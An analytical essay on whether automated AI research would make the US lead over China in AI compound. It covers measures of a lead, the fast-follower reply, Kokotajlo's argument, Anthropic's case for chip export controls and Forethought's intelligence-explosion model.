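# Would automated AI research make the US lead over China grow? The compounding-lead argument and the fast-follower reply

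## What an AI lead is, and why automated research might make it grow

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. To make a leading model, a company needs very large numbers of specialised chips, algorithms that determine how the model learns, training data, and researchers who run experiments to find better ways of using all three. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, including unreleased ones. American companies currently have the frontier models, and Chinese companies are some months behind by most estimates.

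The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the contest between the superpowers will intensify as developers approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. AI companies already use their own models to help with AI research. If such systems take over most of that research, the leading country might gain a permanent lead, or its rivals might keep catching up by copying it. A separate RAND report describes these outcomes as lasting, self-reinforcing dominance and a temporary head start.

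### Three measures of a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean several things, and people on opposite sides of the dispute often have different ones in mind.

The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the capability the follower has now. If a Chinese company finishes a model in December that matches an American model from June, the calendar lag is six months. The capability gap is the difference in ability between their best models at the same moment. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

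The three measures agree while both sides advance at the same steady pace, but they diverge when the pace changes. Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader's research suddenly becomes five times as fast and stays that fast. Capability has no natural unit, so we can measure it in years of progress at the old pace.

| Situation | Calendar lag | Capability gap (years of progress at the old pace) | Catch-up time |
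|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides at the old pace | 6 months | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Leader at five times the old pace for six months, follower still at the old pace | 6 months | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Follower now speeds up fivefold as well | 6 months | 2.5 | 6 months |
| Both at five times the old pace, follower has halved its lag | 3 months | 1.25 | 3 months |

At the new speed, a six-month lag equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Between the first row and the last, the calendar lag halves while the capability gap more than doubles, so China could correctly be described as catching up in time and falling further behind in capability.

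The second row shows that the calendar lag is slow to reveal a speedup by the leader. For the first six months after the leader speeds up, the lag stays the same because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before the change. The lag then starts to grow, and if the follower stays at the old pace for another half year, the lag reaches almost eleven months and the gap reaches four and a half years. Comparisons of released models can also miss the newest models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

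### The loop behind the speed-up

The example assumes a fivefold speed-up. The reason to expect one is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

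The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added a threshold, the "crossover" point. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, people supply most of the effort that goes into improving an AI system before this point. After it, the system supplies most of the effort, and every improvement adds to the effort available for the next one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a more recent account in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They calculate that once models match expert researchers at running costs like today's, the chips of one leading company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now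 employ thousands of people. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model back to work almost at once, while new chips take years of construction and manufacturing.

The size of the speed-up is much less clear. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory with human researchers gets about four times as much out of the same computing power each year. Automated researchers might raise that annual rate by a fifth, or double it. Automation might even raise it tenfold if human teams have missed many easy discoveries, though Ball thinks that unlikely. A gain of a fifth would barely change the first row of the table above, while a tenfold gain would go beyond the remaining rows. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far fall short of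 what an explosion would require, even though AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

### The compounding argument

The case for a growing American lead needs four premises.

1. AI speeds up AI research. As models do more of the work, each year brings more progress than the last.
2. The leader has the better AI researcher. Its strongest model works in its own laboratories first, so its research speeds up earlier and by more.
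3. The speed-up outruns what the follower can copy. Discoveries accumulate inside the leading companies faster than they reach rivals through publication, hiring, imitation or theft.
4. The resulting gap matters. It gives the leader economic or military power that the follower cannot offset.

The premise about the better AI researcher is partly about chips, because the number of copies of a model that a company can run depends on its compute, the computing power available to train, test and run models. If two countries have equally good models, the one with more compute has the bigger automated workforce.

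The argument depends largely on whether the follower can copy the leader's speedup. Suppose AI speeds up research for the leader first, and the follower gets the same speedup six months later. The capability gap then widens enormously, but the follower is still six months behind. For the lag in time to grow, the follower must take longer than the leader to make the same progress, perhaps because it has fewer chips or never learns the methods that made the leader fast.

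Discussions of why a gap would matter usually refer to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a degree of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* applies a similar idea to the rivalry with China and predicts that AI far beyond human ability will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Chan and colleagues make the more guarded claim that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect might tempt rivals to strike first.

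Even a large lead in AI research might not give a country a decisive advantage, for two reasons. First, the advantage may depend on rapid change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional among technologies. Second, a lead in AI research might not quickly carry over to other fields. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought that a system able to automate AI research would be good at nearly everything else. Others expected it to need costly new data and slow trial and error in fields such as materials science or manufacturing. If the second group is right, a country could be years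 ahead in AI research and, for a while, gain little military or industrial advantage from it.

### The fast-follower reply

Those who expect the lead to stay short have premises of their own.

1. Later is cheaper. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls every year.
2. Ideas leak. Followers learn from papers, from new employees, from products and sometimes from spies.
3. Rivals can use models that are on sale. A follower can put the leader's own AI to work on its research, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice with the name distillation.
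4. Progress may slow before the gap becomes decisive, and a follower gains on a leader that slows down.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds each year. On this trend, a follower one year behind would need about a third of the computation the leader used to train a model of equal performance, and a follower six months behind would need a little under three fifths. But the saving comes from better algorithms, and a Chinese company benefits only if it has those algorithms, which American companies may keep secret.

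So how easily a follower can keep up depends heavily on leaks. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the economic reason to expect leaks to help followers. Software and algorithms are "non-rival" goods, meaning that one company's use of an algorithm doesn't leave less of it for others. Bostrom was writing about a field in which Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and departing staff and interns carried ideas between firms. Even in that field, copying took time and effort, and the inventor of an idea had a brief monopoly on it.

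The two arguments disagree about how much that brief monopoly matters. If copying takes three months, the leader stays three months of progress ahead at the old pace of research, but the equivalent of fifteen months ahead if research runs five times faster. Unless copying speeds up too, the same delay therefore produces a large capability gap, even if no one becomes more secretive. Followers might copy faster by buying access to a model that is good at AI research and using it to study and reproduce other people's methods, but the leader may not sell its best model.

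The possibility of a slowdown is the most studied and the most disputed. Chan and colleagues list four frictions. Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and either could run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some processes also take time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. Whether the first friction outweighs the gains from automation depends largely on the returns to software research, a central quantity in the first formal model of the problem. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on the frictions mixed, and in places missing, but on balance consistent with an explosion.

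The experts at the Toner workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. Some described a "fizzle", in which AI automates more and more of the research but the gains are too small to keep the loop going. Others cited Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about bottlenecks. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the remaining fifth at their old speed, research as a whole would go only five times as fast. A third group expected progress to keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. The participants also concluded that new data might not settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence, for example by treating a bottleneck as a lasting limit or as the next thing to automate.

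If the leader slows down, a fast-moving follower can catch up quickly. In the third row of the table, both sides are moving at five times the old pace, so if the leader stops making progress, the follower closes the entire two-and-a-half-year gap within six months. The follower's main worry is then what the leader does during those six months.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, worked through most of these questions years before automated research was practical. In Bostrom's scenario, a single project pulled far ahead in a sudden burst of progress. Many critics found that implausible and expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with progress spread over many competitors, but ten to a hundred times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted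 the critics' picture and argued that one project might still gain a decisive advantage, with a probability of at least 30 per cent.

The argument begins with military history. New ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years a leading state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. If history runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much as those thirty years. Could anyone build up such a lead? Kokotajlo imagines a set of projects that make discoveries and either publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard and everything public. The project with the largest hoard then has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more, and its advantage grows. Leaks would erode it, but Kokotajlo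 expected leaks and espionage to increase only a little while research sped up enormously. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. (One figure in the post is off. It equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, where a speed-up of ten to a hundred times gives 5 to 50.)

In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The original post had confused a lead in ideas, which resembles the capability gap, with a lead in "clock time", which is the catch-up time, or how long the second project needs to reach the first one's present stock of ideas. The review compares two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI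 projects follow the same pattern if each one keeps everything to itself.

If most ideas are public, the follower does better still. Suppose only a tenth of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and the rest from a pool that both sides share. The pool speeds up both sides, so the gap in ideas grows slightly, but the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position shrinks dramatically. If both sides go ten times as fast and the gap in ideas hardly changes, a three-year lead falls to under four months.

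The correction may do only limited damage to the compounding argument. When a commenter asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time, Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and thought a better model would probably work that way. If so, the example of the two cars favours the leader, because the distance between them matters rather than the time. The wind is a harder problem for the argument, since it keeps even the distance from growing much. Kokotajlo replied that this depends on how much of the progress happens in secret. If a single corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years, Kokotajlo wrote, that would probably be enough.

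## Anthropic's case for chip controls, 2025 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the compounding argument to urge the US government to tighten these export controls. It expects a rival short of chips to fall further behind once AI does the research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several colleagues made this case in essays, testimony and a policy paper between January 2025 and December 2026. During that time they added a mechanism to the argument, but some of Anthropic's own disclosures complicated it.

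### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its main example is the Gulf War, where an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman AI to do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might be enough.

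The lead also mattered for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its systems, while the same pause would cause a country two months ahead to lose its lead.

Chips matter less in Aschenbrenner's argument than in Anthropic's. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese factories could already make adequate AI chips, at perhaps two to three times the American cost for the same performance, and that China would probably build power stations faster. Better algorithms might keep the United States ahead, and within a few years they could be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power. But someone could explain those algorithms in a one-hour call, and Aschenbrenner considered the laboratories' security so weak that China could simply steal them. If China stole an automated researcher, it could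 start its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner therefore gave keeping secrets from China a higher priority than keeping chips from it.

### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost very little. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls were still worthwhile, even though R1 had made them look pointless because Chinese engineers built it while the controls were in force.

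In the essay, Amodei estimated the yearly efficiency gain from better algorithms at about fourfold, but said companies use the savings to build better models and spend as much as before, or more. He argued that DeepSeek's low cost fit this trend, since the company had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, for less money. DeepSeek also reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around a billion dollars, which Amodei guessed was a half to a third of what a major American developer had.

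Building frontier models, however, was getting more expensive. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", and China might even move ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China lacked them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He wrote that because AI can eventually help make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", but said it was unclear whether the American monopoly would last.

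In *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, the news site 404 Media objected that Amodei's essay comes down to an ultimatum between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. A Chinese AI engineer, whose rebuttal appeared in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, expected neither outcome. The engineer argued that controls might change the pace of the competition but would not lock China out. Amodei could accept most of that, because a temporary delay can still matter if the most important events happen before it ends.

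Over the following year, Anthropic put its case more strongly. Testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Access to chips is controllable in the sense that a government can block shipments more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading.

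At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) also reports that he claimed an American lead of "many years". That would fit the lead in making chips, but hardly the lead in AI models, which Anthropic put at only months both before and after Davos.

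### The chain from chips to a lasting lead

The 2025 essay had only a clause on how a temporary lead might become durable. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, describes the steps.

1. The United States and its allies have much more compute than China, and the gap is widening. One study cited in the paper estimates that tighter controls would leave America with about eleven times as much as China's AI sector.
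2. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments.
3. More experiments yield more algorithmic improvements, and each improvement gets more out of every chip the laboratory owns.
4. As AI models do more of the research, they help to build their own successors, and the loop tightens.
5. The advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms, and then "a durable lead in AI itself".

Anthropic says China is close behind the US in AI because it has talented researchers and its companies use two workarounds. They get American chips through smugglers or use them in foreign data centres, and they copy American models through distillation. If the US and its allies stopped both workarounds, Anthropic writes, they might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

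The paper describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, American AI underpins the world economy, and the lead attracts allies and talent, which strengthen it further. In the other, Washington has failed to act or has loosened the rules. Chinese models trail by a few months, and China compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, adequate systems abroad. The paper doesn't include a scenario in which China keeps up despite tighter controls, or one in which America stays ahead despite looser controls because its companies have more money, though either would count against the policy.

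Anthropic also says that calling the contest a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing struggle for advantage, in which a country with slightly weaker models could still win by using them better. But the paper also refers to locking in a lead and to a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", which is consistent with a contest that has no end only if a long enough lead sustains itself.

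### What 12 to 24 months would take

Anthropic gives no calculation for its range, but some arithmetic shows what it implies. The paper describes a calendar lag, in which China matches the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030 in the favourable scenario. Suppose the lag was six months in mid-2026.

If the lag reached 12 months by mid-2028, the best Chinese models would then match the American frontier of mid-2027. Chinese companies would have covered 18 months of American progress in 24 months. That could happen without any slowdown in China if American research sped up enough.

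With a 24-month lag, Chinese models in mid-2028 would only match the American frontier of mid-2026. Chinese companies would have taken two years to make the progress that American companies made in six months. A later American speed-up could not cause this, because American companies had already made that progress by mid-2026. Chinese research would have to slow to about a quarter of the earlier American pace, which would require a severe loss of chips, access to American models, or both.

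The elevenfold advantage in compute gives another way to estimate the lag. Assume that both countries know the same algorithms, that their stocks of chips stay fixed at eleven to one, and that a model's ability depends on chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. China then reaches America's present level once efficiency has risen elevenfold. At Amodei's rate of four times a year, that takes

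log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years,

or about 21 months, which is inside Anthropic's range. But if automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise sixteenfold a year and the same advantage in chips would be worth only about ten months. So long as the follower learns the algorithms, faster progress shortens the lag that a given advantage in chips can buy.

### From experiments to automated researchers

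How much does extra compute speed up the search for algorithms? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two countries have equally many, equally good human researchers and one has eleven times the compute, its software progress is 11^0.45, or about 2.9, times as fast. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the country with more compute has no more researchers to come up with ideas, so it wastes much of its advantage.

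Automation changes that, because the researchers now run on chips too. A country with eleven times the compute can have eleven times as many AI researchers and eleven times the computing power for their experiments. Because the two exponents add up to one, progress is then eleven times as fast. The best argument for Anthropic's claim that the loop will tighten is that automation makes each extra chip worth more to research. But the formula doesn't account for discoveries getting harder to make or for what the follower learns from the leader, which could undo the effect.

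Tadepalli used it to examine how far automation has already gone. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, attributed about 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that AI's share is below half once this is taken into account. If so, research depends more on chips, and AI speeds up its own development less, than METR's figure suggests.

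The argument starts from America's advantage in chips. This is its best-supported step, though export controls are only part of the reason for the advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the gap to both the controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Amodei wrote in his essay that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. But Chinese companies would also have to pay for those chips, so some of the gap would remain even if Washington dropped the controls.

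### Kaplan's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI progress based partly on how well models predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in passing that better algorithms have dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic also reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. California and New York use that number as a threshold in their frontier AI laws.

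*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports Kaplan's even stronger claim that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

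This is hard to reconcile with the paper of seven months earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more compute. The earlier statement covers a decade or more and the later one covers the last few years, but the emphasis has still shifted considerably.

Strong models may need few enough chips to weaken the case for chip controls. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the same generation in January 2025, although some were weaker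 versions. If Nesov is roughly right, a Chinese company that knew Anthropic's methods could have trained such a model with chips it already owned. Amodei conceded part of this in 2025, when he wrote that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China.

The same facts also support Anthropic's case for chip controls. If progress comes mainly from algorithms, and finding algorithms takes a great deal of compute, a country short of chips will struggle to make its own discoveries even when it has enough to train a model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI progress to speed up as models do more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers. This is partly a guess, because the company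 cannot see its competitors' figures. If he is right, some valuable methods have not spread even between companies in the same country.

Anthropic's researchers also have better models than their competitors can buy. According to 机器之心, the company's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index of general capability, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That gap was larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, successive releases earlier in the year.

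On balance, Kaplan's post weakens the case that controls can stop China from reproducing a known model, but strengthens the case that they can slow its search for new methods. The value of the controls therefore depends on how well American companies keep their methods secret, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. The May paper recommends action against chip smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, but none of its recommendations deals with stolen algorithms or departing employees. Anthropic has since paid more attention to security. In November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

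### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic stands to gain from the policy it recommends. The communication scholar Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company is winning the AI race and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion to investors. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* (2026) that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in late October. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that cheap Chinese models that anyone can download threaten Anthropic's business, and that restrictions on Chinese companies protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, adds that an AI company gains value when people see it as "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary technology firm.

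The company has also accepted some limits on its own business. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve firms anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, as Chhabra told the Senate. McCandlish supports lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 operations, which Anthropic expects to affect it more than most developers. The critics have interests too. Global Times is a state-backed newspaper, and Anthropic suspects Chinese officials and state media of calling the controls futile to influence American policy.

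These motives are not evidence for or against the claim that compute compounds into a lasting lead, but they matter more where outsiders cannot check the evidence. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its assessment, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The precaution is reasonable if algorithms are as valuable as Kaplan thinks, but it leaves the public to judge a claim about self-improving research without the best evidence for it.

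### Whether talk of a decisive race provokes one

Chinese state media read Anthropic's documents as hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized it for recommending tougher measures instead of dialogue. In September, a Global Times editorial described another essay by Amodei as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

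*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to do Liu's own job within about a year, but sees no alternative to joining "the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems anyway. Liu also does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post shows how distrust of one American company can motivate a Chinese researcher, but not that Anthropic's rhetoric started the race, since the competition Liu describes is between companies and would exist without that rhetoric.

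Anthropic answers that Beijing began competing long ago. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its military planners hope that AI will help them overtake the American armed forces. That may justify competing, but it doesn't settle how China would respond to an overwhelming American lead. The education writer Stefan Bauschard puts that question to Amodei in *The Race to What?* (2026). Aschenbrenner, like Chan and colleagues, thought the side falling behind would have an incentive to strike first, and he saw the leader's data centres as the target. That incentive grows as Beijing becomes more convinced that the American lead will compound.

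### Chinese chips and the timing of the payoff

Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main industrial programmes years before the controls, that these programmes have achieved little, and that Chinese chipmakers are falling further behind Nvidia. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had a reasonable chance of making adequate chips in large numbers within a few years. In its paper, Anthropic interprets China's record since then as disappointing.

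This reply depends on timing. Suppose controls hold China back now but speed up its chip industry, so that it catches up in chipmaking in ten years instead of fifteen. The United States gains if the decisive period in AI comes before then, and may lose if it comes later. Amodei expects it to come soon. The 2025 essay gave 2026 or 2027 as the most likely date for AI smarter than almost everyone, and the September 2026 essay, as quoted by Global Times, describes the next three to five years as the window in which AI matters most geopolitically. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept China catching up sooner in exchange for holding it back now.

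### A lead as time for safety

In September 2026 Amodei began to argue that American companies should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The essay proposes first giving evaluators employee-like access inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits among themselves, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Amodei wants to do this while keeping the American lead.

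If leads compound, a leader that slows its research also slows the growth of its lead. The lead can then widen only if China slows down even more. Amodei expects that it would, and says in the passage Global Times quotes that measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly".

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicts himself by calling for cooperation with China while trying to hold it back. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), similarly argues that a government Amodei calls a "grave danger" is unlikely to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledges that the study looked at the public, not political leaders.

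Anthropic holds that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner went further and proposed that, once it was clear that America would win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the technology. China would have to trust that promise when it could no longer enforce it.

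Even with a long national lead, American companies would still be under pressure to compete with each other. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, several American laboratories are at the frontier. If Anthropic paused for six months to study a dangerous model, OpenAI or Google could overtake it while China was still two years behind. Amodei's plan addresses this with agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, but some forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support. Without an agreement, American companies might use up the whole lead competing with one another.

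## Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

Anthropic's policy paper describes in words how AI research might speed itself up. The research organisation Forethought put the same loop into equations in two 2025 papers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (March) makes the basic argument. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (August) estimates how fast and how far the process might go. Both papers are about a single AI developer, but their equations can also be used to work out what happens to a head start.

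The model starts when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software, from choosing research questions to designing experiments, writing code and testing the results. Software here means everything except the computing hardware: algorithms, training data, the fine-tuning of trained models, and the programs that let a model use tools. Forethought holds the stock of chips fixed from that moment to test whether software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The model also leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal review.

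### The returns to research

The March paper explains the mechanism with a toy example. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

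If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The cases differ in the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first example and about 1.7 in the second. When r is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and progress speeds up.

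Forethought's August paper uses a standard growth equation from economics:

rate of software improvement ∝ (research input)^λ × (software level)^(1−β)

research input = (AI labour)^α × (compute for experiments)^(1−α)

AI labour rises in proportion to the software level, because better software lets the same chips run more copies, or better ones. Software counts as doubling when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies. The exponent λ is 0.6. It is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent α is 0.5, which gives labour and experiments equal weight, and β is 0.25, which makes each improvement harder to find than the last.

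Together these equations imply that every doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by

2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα and r = λα/β.

Forethought's median values are 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r. Whether each software doubling comes faster or slower than the last depends only on r, while p affects how quickly the pace changes. A low p means a heavy penalty for adding researchers in parallel. If r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, software must double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles.

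Software cannot improve forever, so the August paper adds a ceiling. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, the median guess, progress speeds up for the first sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, then slows down as r falls below 1.

### Ranges and results

Forethought put a range on each of the four quantities and ran the model many times with values drawn from them.

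| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel research (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in pace at the moment of full automation. Forethought defines that moment as the point when each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers expected such a workforce to speed up AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Their average corresponds to a factor of about 10 for software. The model's equation gives about 15, roughly 2.8 for the extra copies multiplied by 5.5 for their speed. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some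 of the easy improvements.

Forethought's estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits is closer to guesswork. It assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought then adds a further four to ten orders of magnitude, because a brain sees little data, spends most of its time on other subjects, and works within biological limits.

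Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years do. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening in less than four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. These are years of overall progress at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to more compute, so three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software improvement.

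The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the one-year figures, because runs in which progress later accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows. If the pace jumped once and then stayed constant, three years of progress in one would require at least a sixfold speed-up, and ten years at least a twentyfold one. Based only on Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, the chances of those are 60 and 17 per cent. The loop matters more over short periods, since a constant pace would give only about a 21 per cent chance of three years' progress in four months, half the model's figure.

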